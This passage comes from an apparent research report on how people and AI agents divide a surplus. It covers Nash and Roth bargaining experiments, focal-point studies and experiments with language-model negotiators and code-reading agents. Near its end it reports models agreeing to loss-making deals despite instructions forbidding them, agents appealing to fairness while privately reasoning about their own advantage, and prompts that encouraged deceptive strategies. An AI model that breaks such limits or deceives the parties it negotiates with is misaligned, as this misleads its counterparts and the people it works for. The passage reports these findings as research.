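The first result fits symmetry and efficiency, and the second fits independence of irrelevant alternatives. The third contradicts scale invariance. Multiplying player 1's payoffs in the first game by 1.2 and player 2's by 0.6 gives the payoffs in the chip game, so a scale-invariant rule that gives the players 50 cents each in the first game must give them 60 and 30 cents in the chip game.

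In the chip game, player 1 gives up two cents for each cent player 2 gains, the same rate as in the two-plan example. If we read the two-plan payoffs as tens of cents, the Nash solution gives player 1 60 cents and player 2 30 cents, and plan B gives each 40 cents. All ten pairs chose the equivalent of plan B.

The sums were small, and it may be harder to ask for more than half when the other person is sitting across the table. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, also consider the test of independence relatively weak, because splitting the money equally, at 50 cents each, gave up none of the total. Nash's axioms are about utility, but Nydegger and Owen measured outcomes in cents. If the players' utility wasn't proportional to money, the chip game may not have been a rescaled version of the dollar game.

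Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf found a way to avoid this last difficulty in 1979, and they describe the method in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize. If each player's utility is 1 for winning and 0 for not winning, the expected utility of holding 40 tickets is 0.4, whatever the size of the prize and however much the player dislikes risk.

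The bargaining problem is therefore the same for every pair of prizes. The two players' utilities can add up to at most 1, and both utilities are 0 if the players fail to agree. Every efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution gives each player 50 tickets.

In one game of the 1979 experiment, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. When each player knew only their own prize, the pairs divided the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 of the 100 tickets on average. That player would have needed 75 tickets for the expected winnings to be equal.

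This result is a problem for bargaining solutions in general, not only for scale invariance. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, point out that a bargaining solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Telling the players about each other's prizes changes neither, so no bargaining solution can predict an equal division of tickets in one case and an unequal one in the other. This argument assumes that players care only about their own winnings. If they also dislike unequal winnings, learning the other player's prize changes how they value each division.

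In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf had anonymous players divide chips through computer terminals. In some games, player 1's chips plus twice player 2's chips could not exceed 150, which is again the trade-off in the two-plan example. Scale invariance predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. The results depended on what the players knew:

- When both knew that every chip was worth one cent to either player, seven of 11 pairs in the main version agreed on exactly 50 chips each.
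- When each knew only what their own chips were worth, player 1 got between two and seven more chips than player 2 on average.
- When both knew that a chip was worth one cent to player 1 and three cents to player 2, player 1 got about 45 to 52 more chips on average. Equal money required a difference of 60, from a split of 90 to 30.

None of these results matches the scale-invariant prediction. The players started from a comparison both could make, and they moved towards equal money once both knew what the chips were worth.

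### How information changes the agreement

Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested in 1981 whether information about any unit had the same effect as information about money. Their players again divided lottery tickets, but the experimenters stated the prizes in chips. In one condition, each player knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. A player whose prize was fewer chips could therefore argue for equal expected chips, as players in the earlier experiment could argue for equal expected money.

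According to Roth and Schoumaker, the experimenters expected this to shift the agreements, but players still divided the tickets about equally. Agreements moved towards equal expected money only when players also knew what the chips were worth. Equal expected money apparently appealed to players in a way that equal expected chips did not, although players could make the same arguments with either kind of information.

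Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, summarises these results as a ranking of ideas about equality. Players use the most relevant idea their shared information allows, with equal money first, equal lottery tickets second and equal chips third.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) then separated the effects of each player's information. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so the $5 player needed 80 tickets for their expected winnings to be equal. In some sessions, the experimenters told both players which prizes each of them knew. In others, they told each player only that the other might or might not know both prizes. The failure rates below come from the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*.

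| Who knew both prizes | Typical agreement, $5 player first | No agreement, players told who knew what | No agreement, players not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Near 50–50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | Near 50–50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | More than halfway from 50–50 to 80–20 | 19% | 33% |
| Both | More than halfway from 50–50 to 80–20 | 17% | 26% |

The agreement depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player could have revealed the larger prize and proposed an 80–20 split, but usually refused to reveal it. Many $5 players wrote in their messages that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most of them settled for half the tickets.

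Crawford argues that a simple wish to be fair can't explain this, since a player who wanted equal winnings would not hide the information needed to achieve them. In his account, players want to avoid getting nothing, so they use shared ideas about fairness to choose among the possible agreements. The $5 players accepted half because it was the only split both sides could justify with what they both knew. Disagreements were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one idea of equality, or when they hadn't been told what the other knew.

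Roth and Schoumaker tested the role of expectations more directly by giving players different experiences of the same game. As *Nash Bargaining* describes, the prizes were $40 and $10, and each participant played 25 rounds. In two of the three groups, participants thought they were always bargaining with another person, but their opponent for the first 15 rounds was a computer program. In one of these groups, the program let $10 players get up to about 80% of the tickets and held $40 players to 20% or 25%. In the other, it led both types of player towards an equal division.

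In the last ten rounds, participants bargained within their own group and could see how each opponent had played recently. Players with different expectations got different payoffs in the same game, which supports Schelling's view that a division can last because both sides expect it, even if nothing in the payoffs singles it out.

### When equality reduces the total

Splitting a fixed sum of money equally doesn't reduce the total, but choosing plan B instead of plan A lowers the total from 11 to 8. Galeotti and colleagues studied this conflict between equality and a larger total with 112 participants in 22 games. In each game, a pair could chat freely and had two minutes to agree on one of two or three fixed contracts. There were no side payments, and a pair that failed to agree got nothing.

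The table gives the results for the two-contract games in which the equal contract was efficient. The third column is player 2's gain from the unequal contract divided by player 1's loss. The fourth is the contract that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select if players care only about their own money.

| Equal contract | Unequal contract | Gain per unit lost | Solutions choose | Pairs choosing equal | Pairs choosing unequal | No agreement |
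|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 40, 120 | 1 | Equal | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 70, 70 | 40, 120 | 1.7 | Equal | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 70 | 2 | Unequal | 61% | 36% | 4% |
| 60, 60 | 40, 120 | 3 | Unequal | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 120 | 7 | Unequal | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 240 | 19 | Unequal | 30% | 61% | 9% |

People chose equal splits less often as those splits reduced the total payoff more, but they did not all switch at the same point. Galeotti and colleagues can explain this gradual change with either bargaining solution if some players dislike inequality and others care about the total.

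Moving from plan B to plan A gives agent 1 six more units and agent 2 three fewer, so the gain is twice the loss. In the experiment's game with that ratio, 61% of pairs chose equality. But agent 2 would lose three-quarters of its payoff, while the losing player in that game lost only a fifth. In the top row's game, where the losing player lost half, 93% chose equality. Most people would therefore probably choose plan B if they faced the two plans' payoffs in money, although none of these games involved so large a relative loss.

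People rarely chose an equal split when it made one player worse off and the other no better off. When the equal contract paid (40, 40) and the alternative paid (40, 120), only 5% of pairs chose equality. Roth and Malouf found a similar pattern in a lottery game where one player could get at most 60 tickets and the other at most 30. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on (60, 30) and one agreed on (30, 30). The usual egalitarian solution would choose (30, 30). Most pairs' agreements were closer to the version that Stastny and colleagues use, which maximises the lower payoff among efficient outcomes only.

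Adding an option also changed some choices. When the contracts were (50, 50) and (40, 70), 61% of pairs chose equality. This rose to 71% when Galeotti and colleagues added the mirror-image contract (70, 40). Across all the games, pairs chose the equal contract 40% of the time with two unequal alternatives and 35% of the time with one. The increase violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should not make an existing one more popular.

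This is probably because the equal contract becomes a compromise when the players' favourites lie on opposite sides of it. The overall effect is modest, and in three of the 11 comparisons equality became slightly less popular. In the two-plan example, the equivalent change would be to add a plan C that pays (1, 10). People might then choose plan B more often, even if nobody chose plan C.

Players sometimes used chance to settle a dispute. When two unequal contracts were mirror images of each other, many pairs agreed to play rock-paper-scissors by chat and let the winner choose. They almost always kept to the result, although it wasn't binding. When there was only one unequal contract, pairs almost never used rock-paper-scissors.

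The two-plan example also lacks a mirror-image plan, but several bargaining solutions recommend a lottery there. People may find a lottery natural for breaking a tie but not for settling a conflict between equality and a larger total. However, the experiment didn't offer a ready-made lottery with adjustable odds, and people might have used one if it had.

### Labels when people can't talk

These experiments let people exchange offers, and most also let them send messages. In what Schelling called tacit bargaining, players choose without communicating, as two companies do if each submits its program without consulting the other. In their review, Isoni and colleagues knew of no tacit experiment in which the players preferred different outcomes and the outcome with the larger total was the more unequal one. The two-plan example is a game of this kind, so the experiments with labels are the closest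 evidence on what people do without communication.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published one of the earliest experiments on focal splits in 1992. The experimenters dealt four aces between two players, who could claim £10 only by pooling them. Each player wrote down how much of the money they demanded, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than £10. All four aces were necessary, so a player with one ace could block the deal as easily as a player with three.

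The aces still affected the demands. When each player held two aces, 95% asked for £5. Among players with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% for £2.50, the share that matched their aces. Among players with three, 52% asked for £5, 24% for £6 and only 12% for £7.50. If we paired these players at random, at least 17% of pairs would fail because the player with one ace asks for £5 and the other asks for £6 or £7.50. The second cue made demands less predictable, but the equal split remained the most common demand. Players may also have thought that someone who contributed more aces deserved more, so the aces are not a pure test of coordination.

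Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, ran a cleaner test using letters. They asked people to choose between two options labelled X and Y. When matching on either option paid both players $5, 76% chose X, which gives two randomly chosen players a 64% chance of matching. In another version, one player earned slightly more if both chose X, and the other earned slightly more if both chose Y.

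The lower payoff stayed at $5. The chance of matching fell to 38% when the higher payoff was $5.10, and was 46% when it was $6 and 47% when it was $10. All three are below the 50% that players would achieve by tossing separate coins. The reasons for mismatching depended on the size of the difference. When it was ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. When it was larger, most players on both sides chose the option that favoured them.

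These results are less encouraging than Schelling's own experiment with heads and tails, but "heads" may be a stronger cue than the letter X.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether people pay more attention to labels when more money is at stake. They gave 288 students a choice between A and B, expecting A to stand out because it comes first, as in "Plan A" and "Plan B". With equal payoffs of £0.50, £5 or £15, the chance of matching was 75%, 72% and 96%. With unequal payoffs, where matching paid one player 20% more than the other, the chance was about 50% at every stake, and the label had no detectable influence even when players could gain £15 or £18.

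Labels worked better in a different design. Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui put two discs, each worth money, on a grid with a base for each player. Without communicating, each player marked the discs they claimed. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. Otherwise, each earned the value of what they had claimed. In some games each disc was close to one player's base, while in others the positions gave no such hint. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

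| Values of the two discs | Each disc close to one base | Positions give no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

With values of 6 and 5, claiming the nearer disc raised the players' expected share to 65%, but with values of 10 and 1, the discs' positions made no significant difference. Crawford and colleagues used payoffs close to 6 and 5 with the letters X and Y, and their players matched only 46% of the time. Labels can thus help players coordinate despite some conflict of interest, but not when the conflict is as large as the one plan A would create.

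### What explains the contrast

Part of the answer may be that a letter doesn't indicate who should get what. A player has to work out which side X favours, and then accept that only because of the letter. A disc's position assigns it to a person directly, as many everyday property rules do. This would also explain why labels attached to players seem to work better than labels attached to options. Isoni and colleagues regard the question as open. If people follow positions because they resemble ownership, these labels also partly reflect ideas about fairness.

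An experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1993 illustrates how labels on players can affect which outcome they reach. Each player preferred a different outcome, and in the basic game pairs reached player 1's favourite only 19% of the time. When player 1 moved first, this rose to 62%, although player 2 couldn't see the move. Giving player 1 an extra option that was worse than either agreement had nearly the same effect. Both changes made player 1 stand out, although neither should matter in standard theory. When player 1 could send a non-binding message, pairs reached player 1's favourite 96% of the time.

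Conflicts of interest weaken the effect of labels more than unequal payoffs do. In a game with a label cue and unequal payoffs, following the cue may leave one player with less than the other and also with less than that player could have had. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two effects with the pizza night game, in which a couple must choose between two pizza restaurants without talking. One of them likes pizza more, but neither cares which restaurant they go to. Even when the payoffs were 17 and 4, pairs agreed more often than when one preferred pizza and the other curry. They agreed less often than with equal payoffs, so inequality matters too.

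Hiding the conflict doesn't make players more likely to follow the position cue either. In 2019, the team that designed the disc experiments told some players only what the discs were worth to themselves, so these players didn't know whether their interests clashed. They followed the cue less often than players who knew there was a conflict.

Researchers have proposed two main accounts of how people reason in these games. In team reasoning, each player thinks about what would be best for the pair and follows the rule that both are most likely to find. With equal payoffs, this leads both players to choose the option with the prominent label. In level-k reasoning, players differ in how many steps ahead they think, and each assumes the other thinks one step less.

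In the two-plan example, suppose players at the first step expect the other to pick at random. Each then chooses its own favourite, which is plan A for agent 1 and plan B for agent 2. A player at the second step expects the other to do this, so it chooses the other's favourite. The players match only if one is at the first step and the other at the second. If both are at the same step, they both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's, and they mismatch, so more thought doesn't reliably help. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people probably use both kinds of reasoning in different games, and that neither has been established as the default.

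Players prioritize cues differently when they can communicate. In a 2014 version of the disc experiment, players could see each other's claims and adjust them for 90 seconds. They first avoided leaving money unclaimed and then tried to make earnings as equal as possible. Schelling had expected cues that work in tacit bargaining to work in open bargaining too, but the discs' positions mattered only when several agreements were equally good on both counts, and then they influenced who got the larger share.

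### What might apply to AI agents

AI agents can face conflicting notions of equality even if they don't share human psychology. In the two-plan example, equal payoffs, equal chances of each agent's favourite plan and equal fractions of each agent's best payoff lead to three different outcomes. Agents that know the payoffs can calculate all three. Transparency could therefore give them more standards to disagree about, as happened to some players who knew both prizes.

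In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) studied people negotiating over several issues at once. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also encourage risk-taking and conflict. Good agreements depended on being able to bargain over the issues as a bundle. This suggests that two companies with several projects should decide whether to negotiate over them jointly before they choose a rule for dividing the gains.

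Arbitrary cues may be weak for AI agents too, because the company that loses from a convention such as "take the first plan listed" has a reason to look for another. Programs could follow a convention more consistently than people do, but only if their designers expected the other side's program to follow the same one.

Shared background may affect which split people find focal. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing found in 2014 that players in India were more likely than players in the United States to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while a prompt towards the equal outcome had more effect on the American players. Developers in different places might likewise disagree about which cue is obvious.

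The appeal of equal money is less likely to carry over to AI agents. People knew what a dollar could buy, and they gave much less weight to equal prizes in chips. The payoff numbers inside two programs have no common unit, so they resemble chips more than dollars. So people's choice of 40 cents each over 60 and 30 is weak evidence that agents would find utilities of (4, 4) focal. Language models may have learned human norms from their training text, but other kinds of agent need not share them.

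Human limits on reasoning may matter less between programs, because an agent that reads another's code doesn't have to guess how many steps ahead the other thinks. But the people who write the programs still have to guess what the other company will submit. If they do so without talking, they are much like the students choosing between A and B with unequal payoffs, for whom higher stakes made no difference. If they talk first, they are closer to the pairs that Galeotti and colleagues studied, who failed to agree in only 3% of the games with two contracts. Those pairs chose from a short fixed list, with at most £12 at stake for either player. Roth's players could also exchange messages, but they had 100 tickets to divide and more than one way to define an equal split, and they failed to agree far more often.

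## How do AI agents divide a surplus in experiments?

In experiments, AI agents usually cooperate when they all want the same agreement. They do worse when several good agreements are possible, and much worse when their designers have trained them on different standards. Language models reach deals more reliably, and their deals tend towards an even split, but the shares depend on which company made the model and on its prompt.

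### Agents trained apart

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained small learning agents on four repeated games. They then tested the agents in self-play, where an agent meets the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, where it meets one that trained separately, as two companies' agents would have. An agent can do well in self-play by settling into a habit with its partner, and cross-play shows whether that habit works with other agents.

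Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour.

The other two were asymmetric bargaining games. One was a repeated version of the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other was a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, which gives the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. Players who care about equality would sometimes let the worse-off player take a disagreement coin.

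The agents learned by one of two methods. In the first, called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns next. The designers don't give it a standard of fairness. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, the designer sets a standard by choosing a welfare function, which is a formula that scores outcomes for the pair. The agent learns the joint behaviour with the highest score and how to punish a partner that defects.

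Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions for the second method: the total payoff, and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. If the penalty is *β* times the difference between the two payoffs, plan A scores 11 − 9*β* and plan B scores 8 in a single play of the two-plan example. Agents using this second welfare function therefore choose plan B if *β* is above 1/3.

In the social dilemmas, agents that had trained separately typically still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same welfare function, and far worse if they had different ones. A pair got full marks for reaching the best outcome under either welfare function, so the low scores reflect waste and not just a failure to satisfy one particular function.

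LOLA agents also failed in the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), although they all used the same algorithm, because different training runs had settled on different efficient outcomes. Two companies could thus train their agents separately with the same code and get one that settles on plan A and one that settles on plan B.

These failures come from the agents' different standards, not from greed. Suppose agent 1 learned to maximise the total and agent 2 learned to avoid inequality. Agent 1 chooses plan A, agent 2 chooses plan B, and both get 0. If the companies had swapped standards, each agent would choose the plan that favours the other, and both would still get 0.

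### Agents with more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Each agent starts with one welfare function from its own set of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from its set. Before punishing its partner, it checks whether a different welfare function could explain the partner's behaviour, and it punishes only what it classes as defection.

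In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. But finding a common standard takes time. If two agents in a repeated game each chose at random between two plans until they matched, they would mismatch once on average before matching. If they met only once, they would mismatch half the time.

The results for the new Coin Game were less clear. The table gives the score for each combination of standards, where 1 is the best possible.

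| One player's standards | Other player: total only | Other player: inequality-averse only | Other player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two players' positions in this game differ, so the score depends on which player has which standard. A mismatched pair scored 0.12 when the worse-off player disliked inequality and its partner maximised the total, and 0.92 when the standards were swapped. A likely reason is that a worse-off player who dislikes inequality takes disagreement coins, and its partner mistakes this for defection and punishes it. A worse-off player that maximises the total leaves those coins alone, so its partner has nothing to punish.

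The score also depends on which player becomes flexible. In the pair that scored 0.12, giving both standards to the agent that maximised the total raised the score to 0.91, while giving both to its partner raised it only to 0.69.

But partners can exploit this flexibility, just as stubborn programs exploit yielding ones. If agent 1 accepts either plan in the two-plan example, agent 2's company gains by removing plan A from its own agent's set. Each company therefore has a reason to add standards to prevent clashes, but also to remove them to improve its share.

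Stastny and colleagues argue that better design can't remove this trade-off. Their argument can be followed in the two-plan example:

1. Suppose that two agents with the total-maximising policy choose plan A and that two with the inequality-averse policy choose plan B. Suppose also that in neither pair can an agent gain by changing its policy alone.
2. Let a total-maximising agent 1 meet an inequality-averse agent 2. If agent 1 got more than 4, then an inequality-averse agent 1 could gain by switching to the total-maximising policy against this same partner. That contradicts the first step, so agent 1 gets at most 4.
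3. By the same reasoning, agent 2 gets at most 1. Otherwise a total-maximising agent 2 could gain by switching to the inequality-averse policy.

The agents can therefore get at most (4, 1) from the clash, even though a fair coin would give them (7, 2.5). If their policies settled the clash on better terms, at least one company could profit by adopting a standard just to get those terms. The agents can also do much worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that if both policies punish deviations, each agent may, from some round on, get no more than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to.

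These agents knew each other's payoffs but couldn't read each other's policies. They were also tiny by current standards and had no experience beyond one game. Language models share a great deal of background, which might give them focal points that these agents lacked.

### Language models that can't communicate

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models matching questions that around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. Each question offers a short list of options, and two players succeed only if they choose the same one. The researchers calculated a score by multiplying the chance that two randomly chosen answers match by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and a perfect score with five options is 5.

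People who tried to coordinate scored 1.85 on average in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. When matched within their own family, Meta's Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. Mixed groups of models from several families did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Two companies that use related models may therefore coordinate better than two that don't.

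Some of the failures involved numbers. When one question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000, the only year outside the cluster and the start of a new millennium. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list, which makes it a focal point, but one that few people would think of. Another question offered several prizes, and people overwhelmingly chose money while models most often chose chocolate.

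Longer reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list. This convention works if both agents see the same list, but the researchers had shuffled the options.

Models and people also coordinated worse together than people did among themselves. Adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to the human ones lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Telling the models that they and their partners came from the city in question helped most, and brought their scores up to human levels or above. Two companies could use a shared instruction of this kind to create a focal point, but they would first have to agree on it.

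These questions involve no conflict of interest, so Aharon and colleagues added one with the Bargaining Table, a game on a 9-by-9 board with a square for each player and several discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it.

The researchers paired GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The table gives total payoffs over ten games under four strategies for player 1. Player 2's choices always come from the same set of student choices.

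| Player 1's strategy | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Assign each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

GPT-oss behaved much like the rule that assigns discs by distance. It did better than the students and also left its partner better off. But player 1 did best by claiming everything, because the students often gave up discs and couldn't react to what the other player was doing. When both players claim everything, each ends up with −20.8.

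GPT-oss-120B doesn't seem to have found the greedy strategy, even when its prompt told it to maximise its own payoff. It earned an average of 27.3 with that instruction, 28.5 without it, and 29.1 when the prompt told it to maximise the joint total. Assigning discs by distance is useful between two similar agents. But against a program that claims everything, an agent that does this loses 20% of the value of every disc near its own square and gains nothing.

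In the Bargaining Table, a disc is worth the same to whoever gets it, so sharing equally doesn't reduce the total. The two-plan example is harder because sharing equally can reduce the total. There is some evidence that language models struggle in simpler games where the players want to match but prefer different ways of doing so. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models played repeated games with each other and with people. The models could cooperate, but they played poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the symmetric conflict between two plans.

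### Language models that negotiate

Models almost always reach a deal if they can exchange offers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a payment, for up to ten rounds, and could send messages with their offers. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

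In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The pairs agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before losses from delay, or 66.2% after them. They took about three rounds, whereas fully rational players would need 1.25 on average.

Weaker models sometimes accepted less than their disagreement payoff. One side agreed to a contract that would lose it money, although its instructions forbade this, in 36% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20% of negotiations between copies of the small model Qwen2.5-14B. The flagship models never did so in this part of the experiment.

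The division depended on which company made the model. Across each company's three models, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. Since both sides used the same model, these differences can't come from one side being more capable. Liang and Xu can't tell which part of the companies' training produced the differences.

They then paired the three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, with each other.

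| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT | 54% |
| GPT | Gemini | 43% |
| Gemini | Qwen | 79% |
| Qwen | Gemini | 61% |
| GPT | Qwen | 66% |
| Qwen | GPT | 59% |

When two providers' models swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. Gemini got an average of about 56% of the surplus against GPT and 59% against Qwen, and GPT got about 54% against Qwen. These averages cover both roles, to separate the model's advantage from the buyer's. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rankings may no longer hold.

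Capability mattered between models from the same provider. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the surplus when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, but when they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini got only 35%. Across providers, capability predicted bargaining results poorly. Qwen3-Max created nearly as much surplus as the other flagships in the main experiment, yet it was the weakest seller.

### How the deals compare with Rubinstein's prediction

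Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's payoff would shrink with delay, which allows a comparison with Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. If the proposer's discount factor is δₘ and the other side's is δₒ, the model gives the proposer this share of a fixed sum:

(1 − δₒ) / (1 − δₘδₒ).

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the patient side should get about 94% of the surplus if it proposes first and 84% if it proposes second. Liang and Xu used a version of the theory that allows for the buyer's private information, and its predictions are similar.

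| More patient side | Predicted share for that side | Share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 91% | 71% |
| Seller | 87% | 60% |

The patient side did better, but all nine models divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. Patient buyers got only about half of the predicted advantage over an equal share, and patient sellers about a quarter.

Moving first had an even smaller effect. Averaged over the experiment's four combinations of patience, Rubinstein's formula predicts that buyers get about eight percentage points more when they propose first, but they actually got 1.3 points more.

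Liang and Xu found that patience, capability, the level of demand and who proposed first together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. This analysis didn't include the provider as a factor.

A company can write any level of patience into its agent's prompt, regardless of how much delay actually hurts the company. This gives it a way to improve its share without a better model. But the best level varied with the agent's role and the model, so a company can't simply set the patience as high as possible.

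The models tend towards equal splits, but this doesn't show which bargaining solution they favour. The buyer can pay the seller more or less, and when such payments are possible, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give an equal split. A model might also agree to a near-equal split because it copies human norms or doesn't work out the value of patience.

An agent that appeals to fairness may have a different aim. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare agents' messages with their private reasoning, and found cases where an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning about its own advantage. Agents that could read each other's reasoning would notice this.

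### Three kinds of trader

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people and with Bayesian agents written for the game. Groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1 for the other colours. Each player made three proposals, and a trade went ahead if another player accepted it.

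The Bayesian agents estimated the others' values from which trades the others accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. The others often refused, but the Bayesian agents' groups still captured 74% to 80% of the largest possible surplus. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45% across the three versions.

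People and GPT-4o reached similar totals by trading differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. Nobody knew what a trade was worth to the others, so people relied on a kind of equality that everyone could see, as in the earlier experiments with people. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. These generous trades used up chips that the models could later have exchanged on better terms.

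Each group contained only one kind of trader, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a generous model trades with a Bayesian agent. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding opponents could exploit the models' habit of conceding. Both models date from the first half of 2024, and the newer ones in Liang and Xu's experiment bargained harder in some pairings, so current models may not share this habit.

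### Agents that read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. The researchers asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right for 88% of the programs. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Later models are much better with code and would probably make fewer mistakes.

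The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game. Each match had ten stages. At every stage after the first, a model could read its opponent's previous program and the history of play before writing a new program. The new programs could read each other while they ran. In some prompts, the researchers told the model only to maximise its payoff. In others, they told it to do so without deception or exploitation, and in others they encouraged deception.

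The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still adapted to their opponents, since only about 10% of later strategies were independent of the opponent's previous program. But they adapted mostly when they rewrote their code between stages, rather than while the programs were running.

Deception brought little advantage. In a simulated population where more successful types spread, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one. Language models may cooperate more readily in this setting than other learners. The paper cites a 2020 study by Hutter in which transparent agents trained by trial and error didn't reach cooperative equilibria.

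Rewriting code between stages might not resolve a clash in the two-plan example. Suppose agent 1's program chose plan A and agent 2's chose plan B. If each model then rewrites its program to match the other's previous program, agent 1 switches to plan B and agent 2 to plan A, so they clash again.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting only one agent rewrite its code at a time. A language model reads the other agent's program, writes the best reply it can, and uses test results to improve it. The agents then swap roles. The agents quickly found the outcome with the highest payoff in three matching games, but were less consistent in a more complex food-gathering game.

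Both agents always got the same payoff in those matching games, so they had nothing to divide. In the two-plan example, taking turns would ensure a match, but the division would depend on the starting programs. Similarly, when companies publish their programs in turn, the division depends on who commits first.

The experiments described here therefore test code-reading and asymmetric bargaining separately.

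| Experiment | Can agents read each other's code? | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained apart | No, but they know each other's payoffs | Asymmetric in two of the four games |
| Bargaining Table | No | Players want different divisions of the same discs |
| Buyer and seller | No, but they know each other's patience | Asymmetric, with payments |
| Chip trading | No | Private and different for each player |
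| Programs written by Kimi K2 | Yes | Symmetric |
| Programs written in turn | Yes | Identical for both agents in the matching games |

An experiment on the two-plan example would need agents that read each other's programs and rank the efficient outcomes differently.

### The standards designers already use

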